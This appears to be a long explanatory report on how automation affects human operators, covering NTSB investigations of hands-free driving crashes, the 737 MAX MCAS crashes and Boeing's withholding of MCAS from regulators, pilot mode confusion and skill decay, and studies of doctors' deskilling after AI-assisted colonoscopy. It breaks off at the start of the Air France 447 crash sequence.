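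The Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said at a hearing in March 2026 that drivers using these systems were much more likely than other drivers to focus on phones or screens. It is unclear how much of this inattention the automation causes, because drivers choose when to use it. They may switch it on for easy stretches of motorway, where they would have looked around more anyway, or because they already want to use their phones. Randomly assigning people to drive with or without it would avoid this problem, but few studies on public roads do so.

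### What crash investigators found

The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation in three Tesla crashes in which Autopilot was on. In one, near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a car drove into a lorry crossing the road, and the car's driver died. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In another, in Culver City, California, in January 2018, a car hit a parked fire engine, but nobody was hurt. Autopilot had been on for nearly 14 minutes and had detected the driver's hands for 51 seconds. The wheel sensors measured turning force, so they could miss a light grip, and they could not show where either driver was looking.

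Two months later, a Tesla in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into a concrete barrier and killed its driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone. He had told his family that the car had veered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, so he can't have trusted it simply because he had never seen it fail. But he had presumably also made many trips on which it behaved well.

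The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) has better evidence about attention, because cameras in the cars tracked the drivers' gaze. It covers two crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise. The system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways but requires them to keep watching the road. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane at night, killing the other driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total, and otherwise looked mostly at the central screen.

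The car gave him no warning because its monitoring software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The software counted a driver as distracted only after more than five continuous seconds looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. None of his looks at the screen in those five seconds lasted longer than 1.6 seconds, so each one might pass as ordinary, but it was dangerous that he saw so little of the road between them.

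In Philadelphia eight days later, a Ford doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. The NTSB attributed the crash to the Ford driver's drinking, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone, that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. It is hard to say how much the automation contributed, since drunk drivers also hit stationary cars without it.

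In both cases a driver just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicles, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. An attentive driver therefore had a chance of avoiding them, but we can't tell from these crashes what the two Ford drivers would have done in an ordinary car, where people also look at navigation screens. The investigators inferred "overreliance" from what the drivers did. Recordings of the same people driving with and without BlueCruise would test that inference better.

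Crash investigations also don't show how common the problem is. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran) reports Ford's figure for total use, but dividing two investigated crashes by a billion miles would not give a crash rate. The NTSB found that the national data on such crashes are probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. A crash in a car with automation also may not involve a failure to watch. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that investigators found in July 2026 that a driver had overridden the automation.

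Ford told CNN that the BlueCruise investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because the limits that mattered were partly deliberate. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, so that it would not brake for road signs and bridges. The owner's manual warned that the feature was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention that limit, so a driver could have read the whole manual and used BlueCruise for years without learning about it.

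## What were the 737 MAX crews not told?

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. Neither the pilots' manuals nor their training covered it.

Two crews encountered MCAS after a sensor failed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Unlike the Uber operator, these pilots were paying attention. They were flying by hand and struggling with the controls when MCAS activated, but they had a poor idea of what was causing the problem.

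### What MCAS did

The tail of a 737 has a horizontal surface called the stabilizer, with a hinged section, the elevator, along its back edge. Pulling the control column moves the elevator and raises the nose. So that they don't have to keep pulling, pilots trim the aircraft by pressing a thumb switch that tilts the whole stabilizer until the nose stays where they want it. The stabilizer is much bigger than the elevator, so if it tilts far enough the wrong way, a pilot may be unable to hold the nose up even by pulling very hard.

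Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 to save fuel. Their size and position tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. Boeing created MCAS to counter the upward push in a tight, high-speed spiralling turn, which manufacturers have to test but airliners don't normally make. Boeing later decided it needed MCAS at low speeds too, and extended the system's range from 0.6–0.8 of the speed of sound to 0.2–0.8, which covers nearly all flying, including the minutes after take-off.

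MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand, the wing flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. It then tilted the stabilizer nose-down for up to about 10 seconds. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches, but MCAS started again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot finished trimming. That makes some sense when the angle really is high, because the danger hasn't passed. But when a sensor was stuck on a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again after each correction by the pilot.

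The pilots could stop MCAS for good with two cutout switches between their seats, which disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. They would then have to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

### Lion Air 610

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) gives the fullest comparison of the two flights with Boeing's expectations. It relies on the preliminary accident reports.

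On the Lion Air flight, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout. As the aircraft lifted its nose on the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. His instruments also showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct those readings. The crew got alerts that the two sides' readings disagreed, one for speed and one for altitude. The first officer asked air traffic control how high and how fast they were flying.

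One bad sensor had caused all of this, but nothing in the cockpit identified it. Boeing had intended the MAX to alert pilots when its angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. They trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They trimmed again and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS. If they had known how MCAS worked, they could have left the flaps out and returned to the airport. Instead they retracted them, and MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes.

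The pilots countered each push, but only partly undid the last few. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the captain had handed control to the first officer shortly before the crash, and that the first officer's trim inputs were too short. The first officer had spent several minutes looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. Neither pilot used the cutout switches.

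The investigators blamed MCAS as well as a lack of proper pilot training (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash*, 2019) and poor maintenance (White, *Lion Air flight which crashed killing 189 was 'doomed' by combination of problems*, 2019). But training could hardly have prepared the crew for MCAS, since nobody had told the airline's pilots about it.

### What changed before the second crash

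Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about a week after the Lion Air crash, and on 7 November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. The FAA warned that a faulty angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and make the control column increasingly heavy. It told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which is one that moves without being commanded, and to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Neither document named MCAS, but Boeing described the system in a message to airlines a few days later.

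By March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines' pilots had a description of the symptoms and a procedure to follow. They had more information than the Lion Air crew, but they had not practised the failure in a simulator.

Shortly after flight 302 took off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one's. The captain's column shook, and his speed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain trimmed the nose partway back up. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS pushed it down again. He reversed all of the second push, but the aircraft was still nose-heavy because he had reversed only part of the first.

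The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and, as far as the flight data show, used them. This was the right procedure and it stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the electric trim while the stabilizer was still too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was gaining speed, which increased the load on the stabilizer and made the hand wheel very hard to turn. The first officer tried it and told the captain it wasn't working.

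About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, so one of the pilots had apparently switched the motor back on. That was a reasonable way to move the stabilizer, but it also reconnected MCAS. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

In the directive, the FAA had mentioned only as an option that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting out the trim motor. On this flight the order of those two steps was critical, and a crew that understood why would have been less likely to cut out the motor too early.

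### How MCAS dropped out of the manuals

MCAS was missing from the manuals because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives the details in a statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true.

One part of the FAA decided whether the MAX was airworthy. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need and published a report that determined what the manuals had to cover. Boeing wanted the group to require no more than "Level B" training, which pilots can do on a tablet in a few hours, because saving airlines the cost of simulator sessions would make the MAX more attractive than a rival aircraft.

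In June 2015 Boeing told the FAA's training group that MCAS could act only in a high-speed turn. When Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, it told the FAA's airworthiness staff but not the training group. In August 2016 the training group provisionally approved Level B training, still believing that pilots would never encounter MCAS in normal flying.

Three months later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX was flying a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He messaged a colleague that it was "running rampant in the sim on me" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A senior engineer confirmed that MCAS now had a wider range, but the chief technical pilot did not pass this on. Within about a week he asked the FAA group to delete MCAS from its draft report, saying it was outside the normal operating range, and he repeated the request in January 2017.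 The group agreed, and its July 2017 report did not mention MCAS.

Boeing admitted that it gained $243.6 million from this conduct by avoiding the cost of simulator training. Boeing was under threat of prosecution and so had reasons to accept the prosecutors' account, and a jury acquitted its chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. But the messages and emails were written at the time of the events, and nobody disputes that the manuals left out MCAS.

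It is harder to know how much a page on MCAS in the manual would have helped. It might have led the Lion Air crew to the cutout switches, or at least given them a reason to leave the flaps out. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and still crashed, which suggests that pilots also needed to practise this failure.

### The pilot as a safeguard on paper

Omitting MCAS from the manuals would have mattered less if the aircraft could have tolerated a slow or confused response from the crew. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that crews would respond quickly and correctly.

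Aircraft manufacturers class each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic by its effects. The class determines how reliable the equipment must be and what procedures and training pilots need. Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which meant it should happen only rarely and might reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's work, but should not destroy the aircraft. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the FAA's rules would not have allowed a single fault to cause it, which would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor.

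The "major" rating depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Boeing told the NTSB it had assumed that they would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. It had also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column and follow the emergency steps they had memorised. Boeing thus counted the crew as a layer of protection between a failed sensor and a crash. It made the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

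Boeing expected pilots to react to an unintended MCAS activation within three to four seconds. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". By the time he responded, he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

The danger of a slow response probably depended on speed, height and how much of each MCAS push the pilots undid. One slow simulator run does not establish a 10-second deadline. On flight 302, the captain began to trim about 12 seconds after MCAS first activated, three seconds after its nine-second push ended, and the aircraft stayed in the air for several more minutes. The Lion Air crew also let the first 10-second push finish before trimming.

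The test result is still strong evidence against the rating. If a failure is manageable when pilots respond quickly but catastrophic when they respond slowly, its overall danger depends on how often they are slow, and Boeing had no good estimate of that. A joint FAA and industry study had noted in 2002 that no method existed for calculating the probability of human error with a particular design. The test pilot also presumably knew much more about the aircraft than an airline crew would.

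### Why the simulator tests could not settle it

Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would, and watched how they responded. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, it repeated the assessment and kept the "major" rating.

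But Boeing did not simulate the cause of the activation, so the pilots got none of the other effects of a failed sensor, such as a shaking control column or alerts about speed and altitude. Boeing explained that it wanted to know how pilots responded to MCAS, whatever had triggered it.

The simulator left out the hardest part of the task. Pilots there had one problem to correct, but the crews in the two accidents already faced a stall warning and conflicting instruments before MCAS activated. Pilots are supposed to lower the nose when the stall warning shakes the control column, but run the unreliable airspeed checklist when the speed readings disagree. The crews also had to notice the trim movement and decide that it was the most urgent problem.

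The same sensor set off both MCAS and the alerts, so a crew facing this fault would always face both together. Boeing could not reasonably leave the alerts out of its tests. Those tests showed how pilots might cope if the stabilizer moved by itself in an otherwise normal cockpit, which a failed angle-of-attack sensor could not produce. Repeating them, even with hundreds of airline pilots, would not have shown how crews would cope with both at once.

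The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how several alerts at once might affect the pilots' response. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, which come down to four changes:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as it had assumed.
- Makers of other large airliners approved in the United States should do the same, and the FAA should alert foreign regulators.
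- The FAA should develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then write them into its rules.
- The FAA should set standards for systems that help pilots identify the most urgent problem when several alerts go off, and then require airliners to have them.

FAA researchers had raised the last of these concerns in 1996, warning that secondary alerts could make it hard for pilots to work out what had originally failed.

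### Would it have looked like a runaway stabilizer?

Boeing's defence was that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS, because a malfunction would look like a runaway stabilizer and they already had a memorised procedure for that. They would hold the column firmly, switch off the autopilot and the automatic throttle, use the cutout switches and trim by hand. The procedure was the same whether MCAS or a wiring fault had moved the stabilizer.

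On the flight before the accident, a Lion Air crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault used the cutout switches to stop MCAS and landed safely. The accident crew also had a fair amount of time, as Fortune (2018) reported that they kept the aircraft under control for about 10 minutes before the final dive.

| What Boeing expected | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots immediately trim away the extra force | They waited until the first push had ended, then countered every push but the last few | The captain began after about 12 seconds and undid only part of the first push |
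| Pilots recognise a runaway stabilizer | Apparently not | Yes, after the second push |
| Pilots use the cutout switches and trim by hand | Never used the switches | Used the switches while the aircraft was nose-heavy, could not trim by hand, and apparently switched the motor back on |

The Lion Air flight counts against the claim that pilots would recognise the problem. Boeing expected them to notice continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts and stopped when they trimmed. A pilot whose trim switch has the expected effect has some reason to think the trim is working. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupted nose-down electric trim, but it did not interrupt MCAS. The crew's experience of older aircraft could therefore have made the real cause harder to guess.

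The pilots on the Ethiopian flight recognised the problem quickly, although the FAA's directive had by then told them what to look for. They then failed at the last step of the procedure, trimming by hand. This is much easier if pilots act before the stabilizer has moved far and the speed has built up, so Boeing's argument depended on crews responding quickly as well as choosing the right procedure.

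### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Investigators still disagree about how much of the second crash to attribute to the pilots. In its final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause. It criticised Boeing's training as inadequate and did not include the crew's performance in the probable cause.

The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, had taken part in the investigation, and both published objections. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had helped cause the crash but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. It said they had used too little electric trim and had not managed engine thrust properly. It also faulted the airline for not preparing its pilots to apply the bulletin and the FAA's directive. The BEA made similar criticisms of the trimming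 and added that the captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot early in the flight, while his stall warning was active.

The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thought something had hit the sensor, probably a bird.

The NTSB and the BEA make a good case for the narrower point that the crew could have saved the aircraft. The electric trim worked each time the captain used it, and he could probably have removed the load on the control column by holding the switch for longer before the crew cut out the motor. An accident report that leaves this out is less useful to other airlines, which need to know what to train pilots to do. But what the crew should have done is easier to see in second-by-second flight data than in a cockpit close to the ground, with a shaking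 column and several alerts.

Boeing's original assumption was still wrong, even if each crew could have done better, because a safety assessment has to predict what crews will do. In 2019 the NTSB found that the pilots on both accident flights, and on the earlier Lion Air flight that landed, all responded differently from how Boeing had assumed.

### The criminal case

US prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge concerned what Boeing had told the FAA's training group and did not accuse the company of causing the crashes. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case if Boeing paid a penalty, compensated the families and improved its compliance programme. In May 2024 they decided Boeing had broken that agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December.

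In May 2025 the two sides reached a new agreement without a guilty plea. Boeing would pay another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and spend at least $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. Prosecutors argued that a trial might end in acquittal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash victims* (2026). O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to refuse, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

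Some of the families asked a federal appeals court to revive the case. The court turned them down on 31 March 2026 and refused a rehearing on 22 May, and its decision took effect on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reports that the new fund is about to start paying out. Divided equally, the fund comes to about $1.28 million for each of the 346 people who died.

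## What knowledge and skill do operators lose, or never gain?

The 737 MAX crews could not have known about MCAS before the first crash, because Boeing had kept it out of their manuals. An operator may also know about a system but misunderstand it, or may have lost the ability to do its job by hand. These gaps can look the same after an accident, when all anyone can see is that the operator did the wrong thing, but they need different remedies. A page in the manual helps a pilot who has never heard of a system, but it does little for one who has read the page and can't apply it, or who knows what to do but is badly out of practice.

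### What pilots understood about their automation

An operator's mental model is their working understanding of what a system does and why. Airline pilots need a good one because their automation has many modes, or settings that change how it behaves. One mode might hold a rate of descent, and another a speed. Mode confusion happens when an operator is wrong about which mode the system is in or what it will do in that mode.

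According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), people most often cite the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994 as the accident that drew attention to the problem. The first officer had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. He pushed the control column forward to keep descending, while the autopilot tilted the stabilizer to make the aircraft climb. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

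Researchers had documented similar misunderstandings before Nagoya. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots of the Boeing 737-300 used its flight management system, a computer that can fly a route the pilots have entered. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of these said the automation still sometimes surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they didn't understand.

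Many of the surprises came from the system changing mode by itself. If a pilot asked for too steep a climb, for example, the system would drop the requested rate to protect the aircraft's speed. Others came from settings that pilots had forgotten to update. One crew levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 but did not enter the new altitude. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

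Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The pilots quickly picked up recipes for standard tasks, but many could not say why the recipes worked. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does during a normal take-off but be unable to work out what it would do during an abandoned one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning facts a person can recite but not use.

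To test this more directly, the researchers had 20 pilots each fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. But just before take-off, the researchers asked how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines and brake, but did not mention switching off the autothrottle, which at that speed would push the throttles forward again.

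The pilots also had to explain how they would leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control suddenly ordered them to turn away from another aircraft. Seven knew no way to do it, and another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked. Later the radio signal guiding their descent failed. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The only sign of the failure was that some markings had disappeared from it.

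These results don't show how often pilots misunderstand automation in general, because Sarter and Woods designed the flight around problems they already expected. In some of the tests, pilots described an action instead of performing it. If they had performed it and felt the throttles creeping forward, they might well have held them back.

More worrying, the experienced pilots did clearly better on only three of the tasks. Pilots seem to learn little about these things from ordinary flying, since the situations that expose a gap in their knowledge are rare and they can avoid most of them by sticking to familiar modes. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The questionnaire may have understated the problem, because pilots can't report gaps they are unaware of. An airline that relies on its pilots to say what they don't understand will miss the same gaps.

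### How much does an operator need to know?

Designers can reasonably argue for telling operators less, because a manual that fully described every function of an airliner would bury the few that matter in an emergency. After the Lion Air crash, the Wall Street Journal reported that a senior Boeing official had given roughly this reason for not telling pilots more about MCAS.

Some of Sarter and Woods's findings support the general argument. The flight management system offered at least five ways to change altitude, and pilots learned a few well and ignored the rest. Pilots who didn't understand the system's rarely used features mostly thought those features were unimportant. Some pilots knew how the autothrottle worked but still gave the wrong answer about the abandoned take-off, so more explanation in the manual would not have helped them.

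But this is a reason to choose carefully which details to leave out, and MCAS was a poor choice. A sensible test is whether knowing something would change what the operator does in a dangerous failure. By that test, pilots need to know how the autothrottle behaves below 64 knots and that MCAS could not act with the flaps extended, but they mostly don't need the formula for an efficient descent. However, designers can apply the test only to failures they have foreseen and taken seriously.

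Sarter and Woods proposed teaching pilots how the parts of the system fit together, as well as the recipes, so that they could work out what to do in situations the recipes didn't cover. They also wanted displays that made the current mode and the next mode change obvious, so that pilots would have less to remember. Both ideas follow from the errors they saw, but these studies did not test whether either would reduce those errors.

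### Pilots who are out of practice

Bainbridge predicted that people who watch a machine do their job would lose the skill to do it themselves. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for this loss in 16 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400. The pilots had about 17,800 flying hours each on average, and all had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments. Only two said they still at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.)

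In a simulator, the pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away) with varying amounts of automation. The researchers counted an error if a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or if the needle showing how far the pilot was off course reached the end of its scale.

By this standard, the pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During arrivals on basic instruments, they missed 7 of 48 speed targets and 5 of 48 altitude targets, compared with 4 and 1 on autopilot. These differences could easily be due to chance. Missed approaches were harder, and the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flying conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

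The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying by hand requires. Without the flight management computer and its map, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it, but then they lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the approach by at least two nautical miles, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Casner told Inside Science that pilots without automation have to do "flat-out intellectual work" to build a picture of their position and keep updating it.

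The researchers also switched off the cockpit's failure warnings, without telling the pilots, and made instruments fail. Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't investigate. Five pilots with a faulty altimeter never compared it with the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots triggered the stall warning, and half of the group triggered it at least four times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

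This study can't show by itself that the pilots had got worse. Nobody had tested them years earlier, and there was no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon. Navigating by beacon may also simply be harder than following a map. Casner and colleagues relied partly on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without practice. Their handling of the controls had held up well, but their memory for procedures had not. Together, the two studies are good evidence that thinking skills fade faster than handling skills, but they don't establish a particular rate.

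Daydreaming may speed up the loss. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes, and those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots get some practice by following along while the computer navigates, but none while thinking about something else. That is plausible, but with only 16 pilots the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8 (calculated from the sample size). Pilots who were easily distracted might also have been worse navigators from the start.

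Other researchers have found more damage to hand-flying skills. *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots* (Ebbatson et al., 2010) linked pilots' control of a simulated airliner to how much they had flown recently. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience.

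Casner and colleagues found no such link with recent practice, but they were unlikely to find one because only two of their pilots practised without any of the aids. They also counted only large errors, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed on average, and a pilot can become less precise and still stay within 300 feet. Precision probably fades without practice, but experienced pilots seem to keep enough of it to fly safely when nothing else is wrong. Long-haul and short-haul pilots fly different aircraft and schedules, so practice may not explain the whole difference between them.

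All these pilots learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warned that their fairly reassuring result on hand-flying might not hold for future pilots if training emphasized that skill less.

### Doctors before and after AI

Medical researchers have compared the same people before and after automation arrived. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without such software once they were using it regularly.

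Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those on "off" days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of the 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the extra misses may have been mostly of less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for a study of this size to confirm this.

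The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter might explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a different mix of patients as possibilities. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

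In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A heavier workload is one plausible alternative explanation. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may be more tired or hurried, and miss more.

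If AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have got used to the software prompting them and searched less thoroughly without it. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for this, since they had 27.6 years of experience on average and it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They could probably reverse a change in attention much faster than a loss of skill.

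A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), fits this explanation but does not confirm it. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, which is not a reliable change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect on them may have been temporary.

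The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error includes a fall to about 23% among the experienced doctors (calculated from the trial's odds ratios), nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case using it would have done little harm to their skill.

Another 2026 study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall during the three years after AI arrived, and that the doctors who were already best at finding adenomas kept improving. Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway, which could hide some harm caused by the software.

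There is less evidence about people who learn with AI from the start. The seven less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was gone. The difference between the first and last figures disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors and patients were involved. So the software helped the doctors while it was on but seems to have taught them little. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported a more hopeful result, that doctors who trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies. The study included only six endoscopists, so the effect of the training is hard to separate from differences between the doctors.

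## What happened when Air France 447's autopilot disconnected?

Airline pilots in 2009 almost never flew by hand at cruising altitude, in training or at work. On 1 June that year, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 disconnected at night, in cloud over the Atlantic, and two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand. The engines were working normally, and the fault behind the disconnection cleared within about a minute. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

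The fullest account is the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), which draws on flight recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed almost two years after the crash.

### Why the autopilot disconnected

An airliner measures its speed with pitot tubes, small probes that face into the airflow. The faster the aircraft flies, the higher the pressure inside the tube, and computers calculate the speed by comparing this with the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three pitot tubes, which supply three separate speed calculations. Electric heaters protect the tubes from ice, but some high clouds hold so many ice crystals that they collect in a tube faster than the heater can melt them. The pressure in the tube then drops, and so does the calculated speed, although the aircraft hasn't slowed down. The blockage usually clears in a minute or two.

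Having three tubes helps if one fails, but a single cloud can block all three. On this flight, two of the three airspeed readings dropped sharply at almost the same time, and the autopilot disconnected.

The same fault changed how the aircraft handled. On an A330, computers turn the pilot's sidestick inputs into movements of the control surfaces, following rules that Airbus calls control laws. Under normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft can't stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers detected the sudden drop in speed, they switched to alternate law, which removed this protection and left only a stall warning. Alternate law also made the sidestick control roll directly, which was unfamiliar to the pilots. In pitch, the aircraft still roughly held its flight path if the pilot left the stick alone. The pilot therefore needed to make small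 corrections to keep the wings level, but hardly any to the nose.

The pilots had little room for error because, at that height and speed, the A330 cruises at an angle of attack only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off the stall warning.

### From disconnection to impact

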